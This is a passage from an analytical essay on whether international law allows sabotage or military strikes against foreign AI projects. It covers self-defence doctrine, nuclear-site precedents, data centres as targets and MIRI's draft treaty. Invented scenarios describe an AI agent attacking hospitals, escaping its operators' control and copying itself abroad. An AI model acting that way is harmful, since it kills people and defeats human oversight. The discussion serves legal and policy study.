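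Limiting the effects of sabotage could also be difficult. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports warnings from a workshop that corrupted data in one system can affect others that rely on it. Sabotage intended only to delay a laboratory could harm a hospital that used its model.

### Threatening sabotage as a deterrent

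In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from racing to build AI far more capable than humans. Under this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tried to gain a decisive lead would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covert cyber operations and, if those failed, possibly by attacking its data centres. Each side would then have reason to hold back or negotiate limits.

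Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence fails. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which to respond. A rival might hide its project, or rebuild it after an attack. The threat of sabotage may also lack credibility, because the United States has said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

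In the comments on the article, one defender of the proposal suggested a clear red line, the use of thousands of AI systems to carry out AI research without humans, which would probably take months and be visible to rivals. Another argued that large projects depend on concentrated computing power, which states can already watch and disrupt. The suggested red line makes the proposal more workable, but only while the most advanced training needs large, visible data centres.

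Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could instead try to prevent such attacks by convincing its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, for example through public commitments or limits on how officials may use the systems. They admit that such promises would be hard to believe if one country were certain to gain overwhelming power. Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range.

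The proposal's legality depends on what each state threatens to do. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that threatened to bomb a rival's data centre would therefore need a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the UN Security Council. Threatening cyber sabotage below the level of force would not violate Article 2(4), but it could be unlawful intervention if the aim was to make the rival change its AI policy. Deterrence has that aim, so a government would strengthen the evidence of coercion by explaining its threat more openly.

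## Does self-defence allow an attack on an AI project?

A government that bombed a foreign data centre without the Security Council's authorisation or the host country's consent would have to claim self-defence. That claim would almost certainly fail if the data centre was only training a system that might become dangerous. It could succeed if an AI system running there was already killing people abroad and only force would stop it. Courts and governments developed the rules in disputes about ships, guerrillas and nuclear reactors, so how they apply to AI is mostly inference.

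### The conditions of self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises an "inherent right" of self-defence against an armed attack. A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council takes effective measures. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate.

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks, and that supplying weapons to rebels is not one. The United States had claimed that it was defending El Salvador when it backed Nicaraguan rebels and mined Nicaraguan harbours, because Nicaragua had allegedly armed Salvadoran guerrillas. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, notes that the United States rejects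 the Court's distinction and treats any use of force as an armed attack.

The Court also held that one state may defend another only if the victim considers itself attacked and asks for help. So a coalition could not lawfully bomb a data centre on behalf of a country that had not asked for help.

Force is necessary only if the victim has no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation, sanctions or cyber defences. According to Roscini, the victim does not have to try these first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. The American measures against Nicaragua were not necessary because they began months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the guerrillas' main offensive.

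Some lawyers judge proportionality by comparing the response with the attack. Most scholars compare the response with what the victim needs to do to stop the attack, so a state may sometimes use more force than it suffered. They still treat a response much larger than the attack as evidence that the state had another aim, such as punishment.

The Court applied these conditions strictly in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. During the Iran–Iraq war, a missile hit a US-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. The Court held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible and had not done so. The second US operation also destroyed two Iranian frigates, which the judges considered out of proportion to a mine that had sunk no ship and killed nobody. They added that necessity is an objective test that leaves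 the defending state no discretion. For a government attacked by an AI agent, proof could be the hardest part, because the other side may hold the logs that show who was running the agent.

A failure to report does not by itself defeat a claim of self-defence. In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated it as a sign that the United States might not have believed its own argument.

### How close must the attack be?

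Read literally, Article 51 requires an attack to have begun. Governments that accept anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, reply that the word "inherent" preserved an older customary right. They usually trace that right to the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and argued that the attack had met it.

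The *Caroline* is a weak precedent for striking first, because the rebels were already fighting and states in 1837 were still free to go to war. Even so, Webster's formula is still the usual standard. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack, but said a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, objected to any reinterpretation of Article 51.

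Roscini distinguishes five situations by timing. The AI examples below are invented.

| Timing of the attack | May the victim use force? | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Yes, if the other conditions are met. | An agent is disabling A's hospitals. |
| Over, but part of a continuing campaign | Generally yes, to prevent the next attack. | The agent has struck three times and is still running. |
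| Over, with no further attack foreseeable | Only within a reasonable time. After that, force is an unlawful reprisal. | B has shut the agent down. |
| Imminent | Disputed, though many scholars say yes. | B has ordered its system to disable A's air defences tonight. |
| Merely possible | No. | B is months from finishing a powerful system. |

Force in the last situation is preventive. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States came close to claiming a right to use such force. Lord Goldsmith rejected any such doctrine in March 2003, in the same advice in which he called the revival argument on Iraq reasonable.

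Much of the dispute is about how broadly to interpret "imminent". Roscini would count an attack as imminent only if it is unavoidable and so close that the victim has no time for alternatives. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test for attacks by non-state groups. Its factors include how much harm the attack would do and whether the victim is likely to get another chance to stop it. The British government adopted these factors in 2017. Bethlehem expected the concept of imminence to develop as new threats appeared. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, names AI as one of the threats the concept will have to adapt to.

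### Attacks on nuclear facilities

The closest precedents for bombing an unfinished AI project are attacks on nuclear facilities, because the attackers wanted to stop a rival from getting a weapon it did not yet have.

#### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons to use against Israel. It also said that the reactor would soon be operating, and that bombing it then could spread radiation over Baghdad. This was an early version of the argument that a state may strike at its last good opportunity, even if the attack it fears is years away.

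The Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's claim. In resolution 487, it strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The British representative said Israel had faced no armed attack and no instant or overwhelming necessity. The United States voted for the resolution on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether it objected in principle to striking first.

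Most international lawyers agreed that the raid was illegal. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar, defended it by arguing that Iraq and Israel had been at war since 1948, so Israel did not need to show a new attack.

Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the government more determined to build one. Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret, and inspectors found a large weapons programme after the 1991 war.

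#### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Israel did not report the attack to the Council or offer a legal justification at the time, and it did not acknowledge the attack until 2018. Syria complained about a violation of its airspace but denied having a reactor. The Council took no action, and few governments condemned the raid.

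This silence is better evidence of political tolerance than of a new legal rule, although some writers treat it as acceptance of strikes on secret nuclear sites. States could hardly accept a legal claim that nobody had made, and Syria had its own reasons not to draw attention to the building.

#### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on 13 June 2025. It told the Council that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and that it had acted at the last opportunity to stop an imminent and existential danger. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

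The US government gave its justification in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), claiming collective self-defence of Israel and saying that peaceful measures had been exhausted. It relied on more than four decades of Iranian hostility, including the hundreds of ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024. It also said it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear weapon unused. It did not claim in the letter that Iran had such a weapon or was about to use one.

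The G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia, China and some twenty Arab and Muslim-majority states condemned the Israeli attack. The Security Council met several times but adopted nothing. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, concluded that Israel's attack was almost certainly illegal on the public evidence, because Iran had neither built a nuclear weapon nor decided to attack with one. Kevin Jon Heller, also an international lawyer, argued that the "last window of opportunity" test was not the law and should not become law. A former US government lawyer who had helped draft Article 51 letters criticised the American explanation as "legal lipstick" in Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*.

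#### The 2026 campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) counts close to nine hundred strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader and many senior commanders. The United States and Israel both invoked Article 51, according to *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026).

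The United States set out its case ten days later, in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). It described the campaign as the latest stage of the conflict it had reported in 2025, and again claimed to be defending Israel as well as itself. It argued that any judgment of imminence had to consider decades of Iranian conduct. It also said Iran had greatly expanded missile production to shield the rebuilding of its nuclear programme.

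The United States' most useful argument was that the conflict had never stopped, so it did not need to show that a new attack was imminent. This resembles Dinstein's defence of the Osirak raid. But the fighting of June 2025 had ended in a ceasefire eight months earlier. The two governments had also held nuclear talks in Geneva two days before the strikes and agreed to continue them, according to *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, an earlier article by Khachatryan for the Center for International Policy. That makes it hard to say that the United States had no alternative to force.

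Later evidence about the nuclear programme also weakens the claim of urgency. According to CNews, the head of the IAEA told the Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025. He could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, so some danger remained, but an unverified stockpile does not show that an attack was imminent.

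Legal opinion on the strikes is divided, though not evenly. *Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an advocacy group, calls them lawful pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat. Khachatryan considers them preventive and unlawful. According to Just Security's summary of its article *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a former State Department lawyer reviewed the American letter and found that it identified no legal basis for the attack.

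Governments were more cautious. France, Germany and the United Kingdom called on Iran to negotiate and did not say whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes. Iran told the Council that the attack met "none of the criteria of lawful self-defence", according to the United Nations, and claimed the right of self-defence for its own response.

On 11 March the Council adopted resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution demanded that Iran stop attacking seven neighbouring states but did not mention the strikes of 28 February. Khachatryan attributes the omission to the American veto and does not read it as approval of the strikes. He considers Iran's first strikes on Israeli and American forces lawful, but not its later attacks on gas facilities, a pipeline and a hotel in countries that had not attacked Iran.

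The fighting continued after a ceasefire in April. In July Iranian forces struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran the same night. Khachatryan calls the bombing an unlawful reprisal, because a broken ceasefire does not by itself restore a right of self-defence. In mid-November Iran was still demanding that the United States lift its naval blockade, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*.

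### Has recent practice changed the law?

Israel and the United States have repeatedly attacked nuclear facilities, but these attacks have broken the law more than they have changed it. The reaction to such attacks has softened since the unanimous condemnation of 1981. Khachatryan argues that when Western governments avoid calling the strikes unlawful, they support a theory of self-defence with no natural limit, under which any state could attack a neighbour it expected to become dangerous.

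But too many governments still object to the new practice for it to have become customary law. The attacking states have not openly claimed a right to preventive war either. They have said that they faced attacks that were imminent or already under way, that diplomacy had failed and that their force was proportionate. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court said that a state tends to confirm a rule when it breaks the rule but justifies its conduct under one of the rule's exceptions.

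That reasoning is less reassuring if states keep the word "imminent" but let it mean almost anything. Khachatryan warns that international law can survive violations more easily than redefinition by the states that invoke it. For now, a government that bombed an unfinished AI project could cite Western tolerance of the strikes on Iran, but it could not show that states had generally accepted a right to carry out such attacks.

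### A system that is months away

Suppose State B is months from completing an AI system, and State A fears that the system could disable A's defences, including its nuclear forces. B has made no threat. A wants to bomb B's data centre before the system is finished.

A has not suffered an armed attack, because training a model causes no death or destruction there, even if the model's purpose is military. The Court said in the Nicaragua case that international law does not limit how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from rules that state has accepted. Similarly, a more capable AI system is not an attack just because it would shift the balance of power.

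The attack that A fears is not imminent either. B would first have to finish the system, find that it worked as A expects, and decide to use it against A. Even the looser British test requires more than a rival's growing capability. A's claim would be weaker than Israel's in 2025, because Iran had recently fired missiles at Israel and held a large stock of enriched uranium.

The strike would also fail the test of necessity, because with months left, A could negotiate, restrict chip supplies, strengthen its defences or go to the Security Council. A might reasonably expect a veto there, but a veto would not show that every other option would fail. Proportionality could not be assessed either, because there would be no attack to measure the strike against. Reporting the strike to the Council would not fix these problems.

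If a private company owned the project, A would also have to attribute it to B. A would have a stronger case if it had proof that B's leaders had ordered the system to attack as soon as it was ready. A state that takes a broad view of imminence might then consider a strike shortly before completion lawful, if no later defence was possible. Roscini's test would still require B's attack to be unavoidable and close in time.

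#### Irreversible harm

Supporters of a looser rule can argue that imminence matters only because it shows that a state has run out of alternatives. In 1837 a government could usually see an army gathering and still have time to respond. An AI system might disable A's defences within minutes, or give B such an advantage that A could never resist it. If A's last chance to act comes months before the attack, requiring it to wait until the attack is imminent would take away its right of self-defence. On this view, a lower probability of harm could justify force if the harm would be permanent. The American argument about an Iranian nuclear weapon relies on similar reasoning.

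The first difficulty is that A could be wrong. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that governments can be confident that weapons exist when they don't. Predicting what an unfinished model will be able to do is even harder, and A would also have to predict what B's leaders would do with it. If A was wrong, the deaths from its attack would be irreversible too.

A looser rule would also be easy to abuse. If A may attack because B is months from a decisive system, B may attack A whenever A has a similar project. The United States and China could both claim this right, and each would have reason to strike first. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival could start the war it was supposed to prevent. The mutual-sabotage proposal carries the same danger because it depends on threats of this kind.

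The objections are a better basis for a general rule, but state A may still be right that it will be defenceless if it waits. A government convinced of that may attack whatever the law says, but a rule that excused it would also excuse governments that were mistaken or lying. The 2004 panel recommended taking the evidence to the Security Council, which at least gives other states a chance to test the claim before an attack.

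### An agent that is already killing people

Suppose instead that an AI agent running in a data centre in B is shutting down hospitals and power grids in A. Dozens of people have died, and B's engineers cannot stop the agent. Because the attacks are continuing, A would not need to rely on a broad reading of imminence. States disagree about which cyber operations count as force, but most would probably accept that an operation causing many deaths can be as grave as an armed attack.

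#### Is it B's attack?

Under the general rules on state responsibility, B is responsible for an agent that its armed forces or intelligence services deployed, even if the officials exceeded their instructions. B would be responsible for the conduct of a company's agent only in limited circumstances, for example if B directed or controlled the operation, or later adopted it as its own. A government licence would not be enough. B might have breached its duty to prevent harm from its territory, but that breach is not itself an armed attack.

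If B's military had deployed the agent, B might still say that nobody intended it to attack A. Most writers think a breach of the ban on force requires intention. Buchan disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026). He points to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States called a mistake. China said the attack violated international law whether or not it was deliberate. Australia and New Zealand have also said that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation count in deciding whether it is a use of force.

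Buchan replaces intention with a two-part test of causation. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen. He keeps this test separate from attribution, so it would not make B responsible for a private company's agent.

In the invented case, the deaths would not have occurred if B's military had not deployed the agent. Whether they were foreseeable would depend partly on testing. Buchan argues that a state which deploys a system without being reasonably confident of how it will behave should answer for almost anything the system does. He applies this even to a system that develops an ability to attack that its makers did not give it, though he thought AI had not reached that stage. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, a government would find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

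Buchan addresses whether a state has broken the ban on force, which is a separate question from whether its victim may respond with force. The *Tallinn Manual* also counts reasonably foreseeable effects when assessing an armed attack, which gives some support for using his test for both questions. But the judges in *Oil Platforms* considered whether Iran had aimed at American ships in particular, which suggests that intention may matter under Article 51. Without an intention requirement, an accident could give the victim a right to respond with force, so the necessity test would have to do more to limit that right. If B admitted the malfunction and shut the agent down, A could claim compensation but would no longer have an attack to repel.

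#### If B is unable to stop it

If a company had deployed the agent, or if it had escaped everyone's control, A would probably rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, as the United States did against Islamic State in Syria. Under this doctrine, a state may use force against a non-state attacker on another state's territory, without that state's consent, if the government there will not or cannot deal with the threat. Terranova finds versions of the argument in South Africa's 1980 justification of its operations in Zambia and Turkey's 1996 justification of its operations in Iraq.

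The doctrine remains disputed. In a 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank, the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. But the UN Security Council had recognised the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by a non-state group, and several governments have since relied on the doctrine. Other governments consider it a way for powerful states to intervene in weaker ones, and Mexico convened an informal Council meeting in 2021 to question it.

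AI strengthens that objection. Terranova expects the poorest countries to be the least able to stop attacks that use AI, so they would lose the most protection. She therefore proposes dropping "unable" and allowing force only where the host state is unwilling to act. Her proposal is about armed groups that use AI as a weapon, so applying it to an AI agent with no human operator would extend it. Such an agent also has no leaders who could surrender or negotiate, and no court has decided whether software alone can commit an armed attack.

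Terranova's proposal may restrict A less than it first appears. If B wanted to stop the agent but could not, it would have good reason to let A's experts in or to agree to a strike. If B consented, A would not need to rely on self-defence. If B refused all outside help while people were dying, A could fairly describe it as unwilling. The difficult case is when B cooperates but too slowly. Her rule would then protect B from attack, while the existing doctrine might let A act.

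#### Necessity and proportionality

A would first have to consider ways of stopping the agent without bombing. It could disconnect its own hospitals from the affected networks, ask B to cut the data centre's power, or ask the cloud company to shut down the servers. If these steps were plainly going to fail, A would not have to wait through more deaths before using force. But A would also need good reason to think that bombing would work. If the agent had already copied itself to other countries, destroying one building might not stop the attacks, so the bombing might not count as necessary for self-defence.

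A proportionate response would be limited to the machines running the agent and would last only until the attacks stopped. Roscini writes that a state defending itself against a non-state attacker must not strike the host country's infrastructure unless the attacker is using it. A could therefore justify striking the data centre more easily than a power station that also supplied a city. If a copy was running in State C, A would need C's consent or a separate claim against C before striking it there. Khachatryan's criticism of Iran's strikes on its neighbours would apply to a government that struck without either.

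A would have to report the strike to the Council immediately. A's right to use force would end if the Council then took measures that stopped the agent, but a resolution that only expressed concern would not end it. On these facts A has a plausible claim of self-defence, and a good one if B's own forces had deployed the agent. If a private party had deployed it, A's claim would depend on a doctrine that many states reject.

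### When a data centre becomes a target

A state with a lawful reason to use force must still choose lawful targets. The law of armed conflict applies separately and binds both sides, regardless of who started the war. Under its usual test, a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage.

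The war with Iran produced the first known test of this question. Drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, reports that two were in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and that US and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. Iran said that the Gulf centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. Neither publication found public evidence to confirm this.

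UNIDIR accepts that a data centre with both civilian and military users may be a lawful target. Moffet and Travers are more doubtful, because a bomb cannot destroy only the military servers in a building full of civilian ones. Even if the building is a lawful target, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That includes harm from the loss of hospital records or water systems that depend on the servers. Both publications discuss physically separating military from civilian computing, and Moffet and Travers argue that states have a duty to do so.

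A data centre that is still training a model raises a different problem, because the model is not yet contributing to any military action. An attacker could argue that the data centre's intended military use is enough, since the test covers an object's purpose as well as its present use. Intended military use would be easier to show for a model under contract to an army than for a general-purpose model that an army might later buy. The engineers inside would normally be protected as civilians. They would lose that protection if operating a dual-use data centre counted as taking a direct part in hostilities, and UNIDIR leaves open whether it could.

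## Can a treaty authorise a coalition to use force?

A treaty could probably make force lawful against a member that still consented when the attack began, but not against a state that never joined. Self-defence would rarely justify an attack on an unfinished AI project, so a coalition that expected a Security Council veto might try to authorise force by treaty. The most detailed attempt to draft such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on AI risk, published in November 2025.

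### The draft agreement

The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus, so each has a veto. A technical body under the council tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits.

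Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. Members must also move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. The drafters estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover a repeat of that run.

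### What Article XII permits

Paragraph 1 of Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. It adds that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because threats from superintelligence could develop quickly. Members can agree to this among themselves, but their agreement does not remove the Charter's requirement of an armed attack.

Paragraph 2 allows any member to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence or intends to start imminently. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but members don't need prior approval to attack. Except in emergencies, they first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

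A definition elsewhere in the draft widens this permission by requiring members to assume that a developer that breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A company that repeated the DeepSeek-R1 training run to make a translation service could therefore expose its country to attack, though the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary.

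Paragraph 3 allows cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Under paragraph 4, members minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter, because it prohibits an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm even if the mission requires the attack.

Paragraphs 5 to 7 limit the purpose and length of an attack. The attacker may not use it to change a government or annex territory, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. As soon as security permits, the attacker must also publish its reasons for the attack and its conditions for stopping.

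In paragraph 8, members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. This could help prevent a war between members. Under paragraph 9, the Executive Council reviews each action, but because it works by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

### Can a member consent in advance?

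Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that validly consents to an act cannot complain of it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. The Commission accepts in its commentary that a state can consent in advance, but the state must actually express its consent, which cannot be presumed.

Article XII authorises attacks on members and forbids members to retaliate, but members do not expressly consent to force on their own territory. A government under attack could argue that it had promised only not to retaliate. The drafters could add a sentence giving that consent, though the American and Chinese governments might not sign a text that explicitly let each bomb the other's data centres.

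Lawyers also disagree about how consent fits with Article 26, which allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm such as the ban on force. The usual answer is that force a state has agreed to is not force against it, so there is no breach to excuse. For a similar reason, James Crawford, who guided the articles through the Commission, proposed leaving consent out of the list of excuses, but the Commission kept it in. Federica Paddeu, an international lawyer, instead treats consent as a defence for force that would otherwise break the ban. The usual answer makes advance consent harder to rely on, because a government that agreed earlier but objects at the time can say that the force is plainly against it.

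#### Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act

The best-known treaty of this kind is the African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, if its Assembly of heads of state decides to do so.

The American international lawyer Oona Hathaway and several colleagues argued in 2013 that states can validly consent by treaty to later humanitarian interventions. They reasoned that a state exercises its sovereignty when it binds itself, and that the promise would be useless if a government could cancel it as soon as it began killing its own people. The American scholar Brad Roth had argued that treaties permitting invasions to restore democracy are illegal. Critics of such treaties mainly worry that a government could sign away its successors' protection from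 invasion, perhaps under pressure from a stronger neighbour.

The African Union came close to using the clause in Burundi. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 troops and said it would recommend using Article 4(h) if the government refused them. The government refused, and in January 2016 the heads of state decided not to send troops without Burundi's consent. They had political reasons for caution, but the case suggests that governments that accepted the clause in the treaty are reluctant to apply it when a member later objects.

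#### The guarantee of Cyprus

Article XII more closely resembles the treaty under which Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed Cyprus's constitutional order when it became independent in 1960. Each guarantor reserved the right to take action alone, solely to restore that order. Cyprus later argued that "action" could not include force and that, if it did, the Charter would override the treaty. In July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, Turkey invaded and cited the guarantee. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish forces went on to occupy more than a third of the island and remain there.

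Each member of the AI agreement could decide for itself when to attack, as the guarantors of Cyprus could. The African Union's clause at least requires a collective decision about crimes that international law already defines. The Cypriot treaty limited the purpose of any action, much as paragraph 5 does, but that limit did not prevent a long occupation.

### Can a member withdraw its consent?

In 2005, the International Court of Justice held that the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time and without formalities. But that consent did not rest on a treaty with a withdrawal clause.

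*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out the treaty rules that would apply to an agreement like MIRI's. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to be able to respond to a rival outside the agreement. A government might also claim a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. Finke considers this likely if an outside state gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

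The better view is that a government which revokes its consent before the agreed twelve months' notice expires breaks the treaty but keeps its protection from force, although supporters of advance consent can argue that it remains open to attack until then. Other members could respond with sanctions or countermeasures, but countermeasures cannot involve force. Advance consent is therefore of little use against a government determined to cheat. It would be more useful if a government had collapsed, or had lost control of a data centre and could not be reached in time.

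The draft also keeps a state subject to Protective Actions after it has withdrawn from the treaty. Withdrawal normally ends a state's future duties under a treaty, but Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows the treaty to provide otherwise, so one could argue that the state's consent to these actions survives. That argument is hard to sustain because the draft describes the departed state as a non-party. The draft cites as precedent Security Council resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions bound North Korea because it was a UN member, and the resolution did not permit force.

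### States that never joined

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention, the training limits would not bind a state that never accepted them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, so they did not breach it by building nuclear weapons. The promise in paragraph 8 would not bind an outside state either. If a member bombed an outside state's data centre, that state could claim self-defence and ask its allies for help.

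MIRI would rather persuade such states to join, by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters and denying chips to those that refuse. If an outside state still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Most of the legal difficulty begins with cyber operations, because members can usually refuse to trade with an outsider but cannot authorise one another to attack it.

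Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the duty not to use force prevails over the agreement, and every member of the coalition owes that duty to the outside state. The article would also override some of the members' promises to each other. The draft obliges them not to impede reasonable measures against outside projects and not to impose sanctions in response to a Protective Action, but if the Security Council ordered sanctions on an attacker, the other members would have to apply them.

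A clause permitting force against outsiders could also conflict with a peremptory norm, which would make the treaty void. When the International Law Commission drafted this rule in the 1960s, it gave an agreement to use force contrary to the UN Charter as one example of a void treaty. If the peremptory norm prohibits only aggression, a small operation might fall outside it, but the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory.

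Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it is void as a whole. If Article XII, the clause on force, conflicts with such a norm, the training limits and inspections would also be void, even though they are lawful in themselves.

A lawyer defending the agreement would reply that Article XII relies on Article 51 and should be read to cover only force that the Charter already allows. That reading would probably save the treaty, but it would give members no new right to use force against outsiders. The drafters could make this reading explicit by copying Article 7 of NATO's founding treaty, which preserves the members' rights and obligations under the Charter.

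### Could the coalition count as a regional body?

Chapter VIII of the UN Charter lets regional organisations deal with threats to peace, but under Article 53 they need the Security Council's authorisation for enforcement action. A coalition would therefore not gain more freedom to use force by qualifying as a regional organisation. The African Union accepted in 2005 that its interventions should have the Council's approval, though it said that in urgent cases the approval could come afterwards.

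In 1983 the United States and several Caribbean states invaded Grenada, relying partly on a request from the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, to which Grenada belonged. The UN Security Council had not authorised the invasion, and the United States vetoed a draft resolution criticising it. The General Assembly then condemned the invasion by 108 votes to 9.

It is also doubtful that an AI coalition would qualify as a regional organisation. The Charter does not define the term, and in 1992 the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, suggested that it could include groups formed to deal with a specific political or economic problem. An AI coalition might fit that description, but a body led by the United States and China and open to every country would be hard to describe as regional. Either way, the coalition could not use force on its own authority, because the general ban on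 force also applies to states that act outside a regional body.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The comparison is politically useful because it explains why rivals might cooperate against a common danger, but it does not supply a legal basis for force. Germany and its allies had attacked members of that alliance, whereas an AI project that is still training a model has attacked nobody. MIRI accepts that superintelligence is not an external threat in the way that a hostile state is.

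### Will states act whatever the treaty says?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* answers these objections by arguing that governments will protect themselves anyway, and that no agreement can stop a party from taking actions it considers necessary for its own security. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes such behaviour as older than any modern treaty.

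This prediction is plausible, since Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites without the Security Council's permission, but it is not certain. In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea's main reactor site and negotiated instead. Even a correct prediction that governments will break a rule does not make it legal for them to do so.

The precedents in the commentary on Article XII mix legal authority with evidence that states are willing to act. Chapter VII of the Charter does provide legal authority, but it gives it to the Security Council. The other examples include Stuxnet, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025, which states carried out without a new Council decision. They show that governments are willing to use sabotage and bombing to stop a weapons programme. The drafters say they use precedents mainly to show that a measure is feasible,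 which is fair but does not make Article XII lawful.

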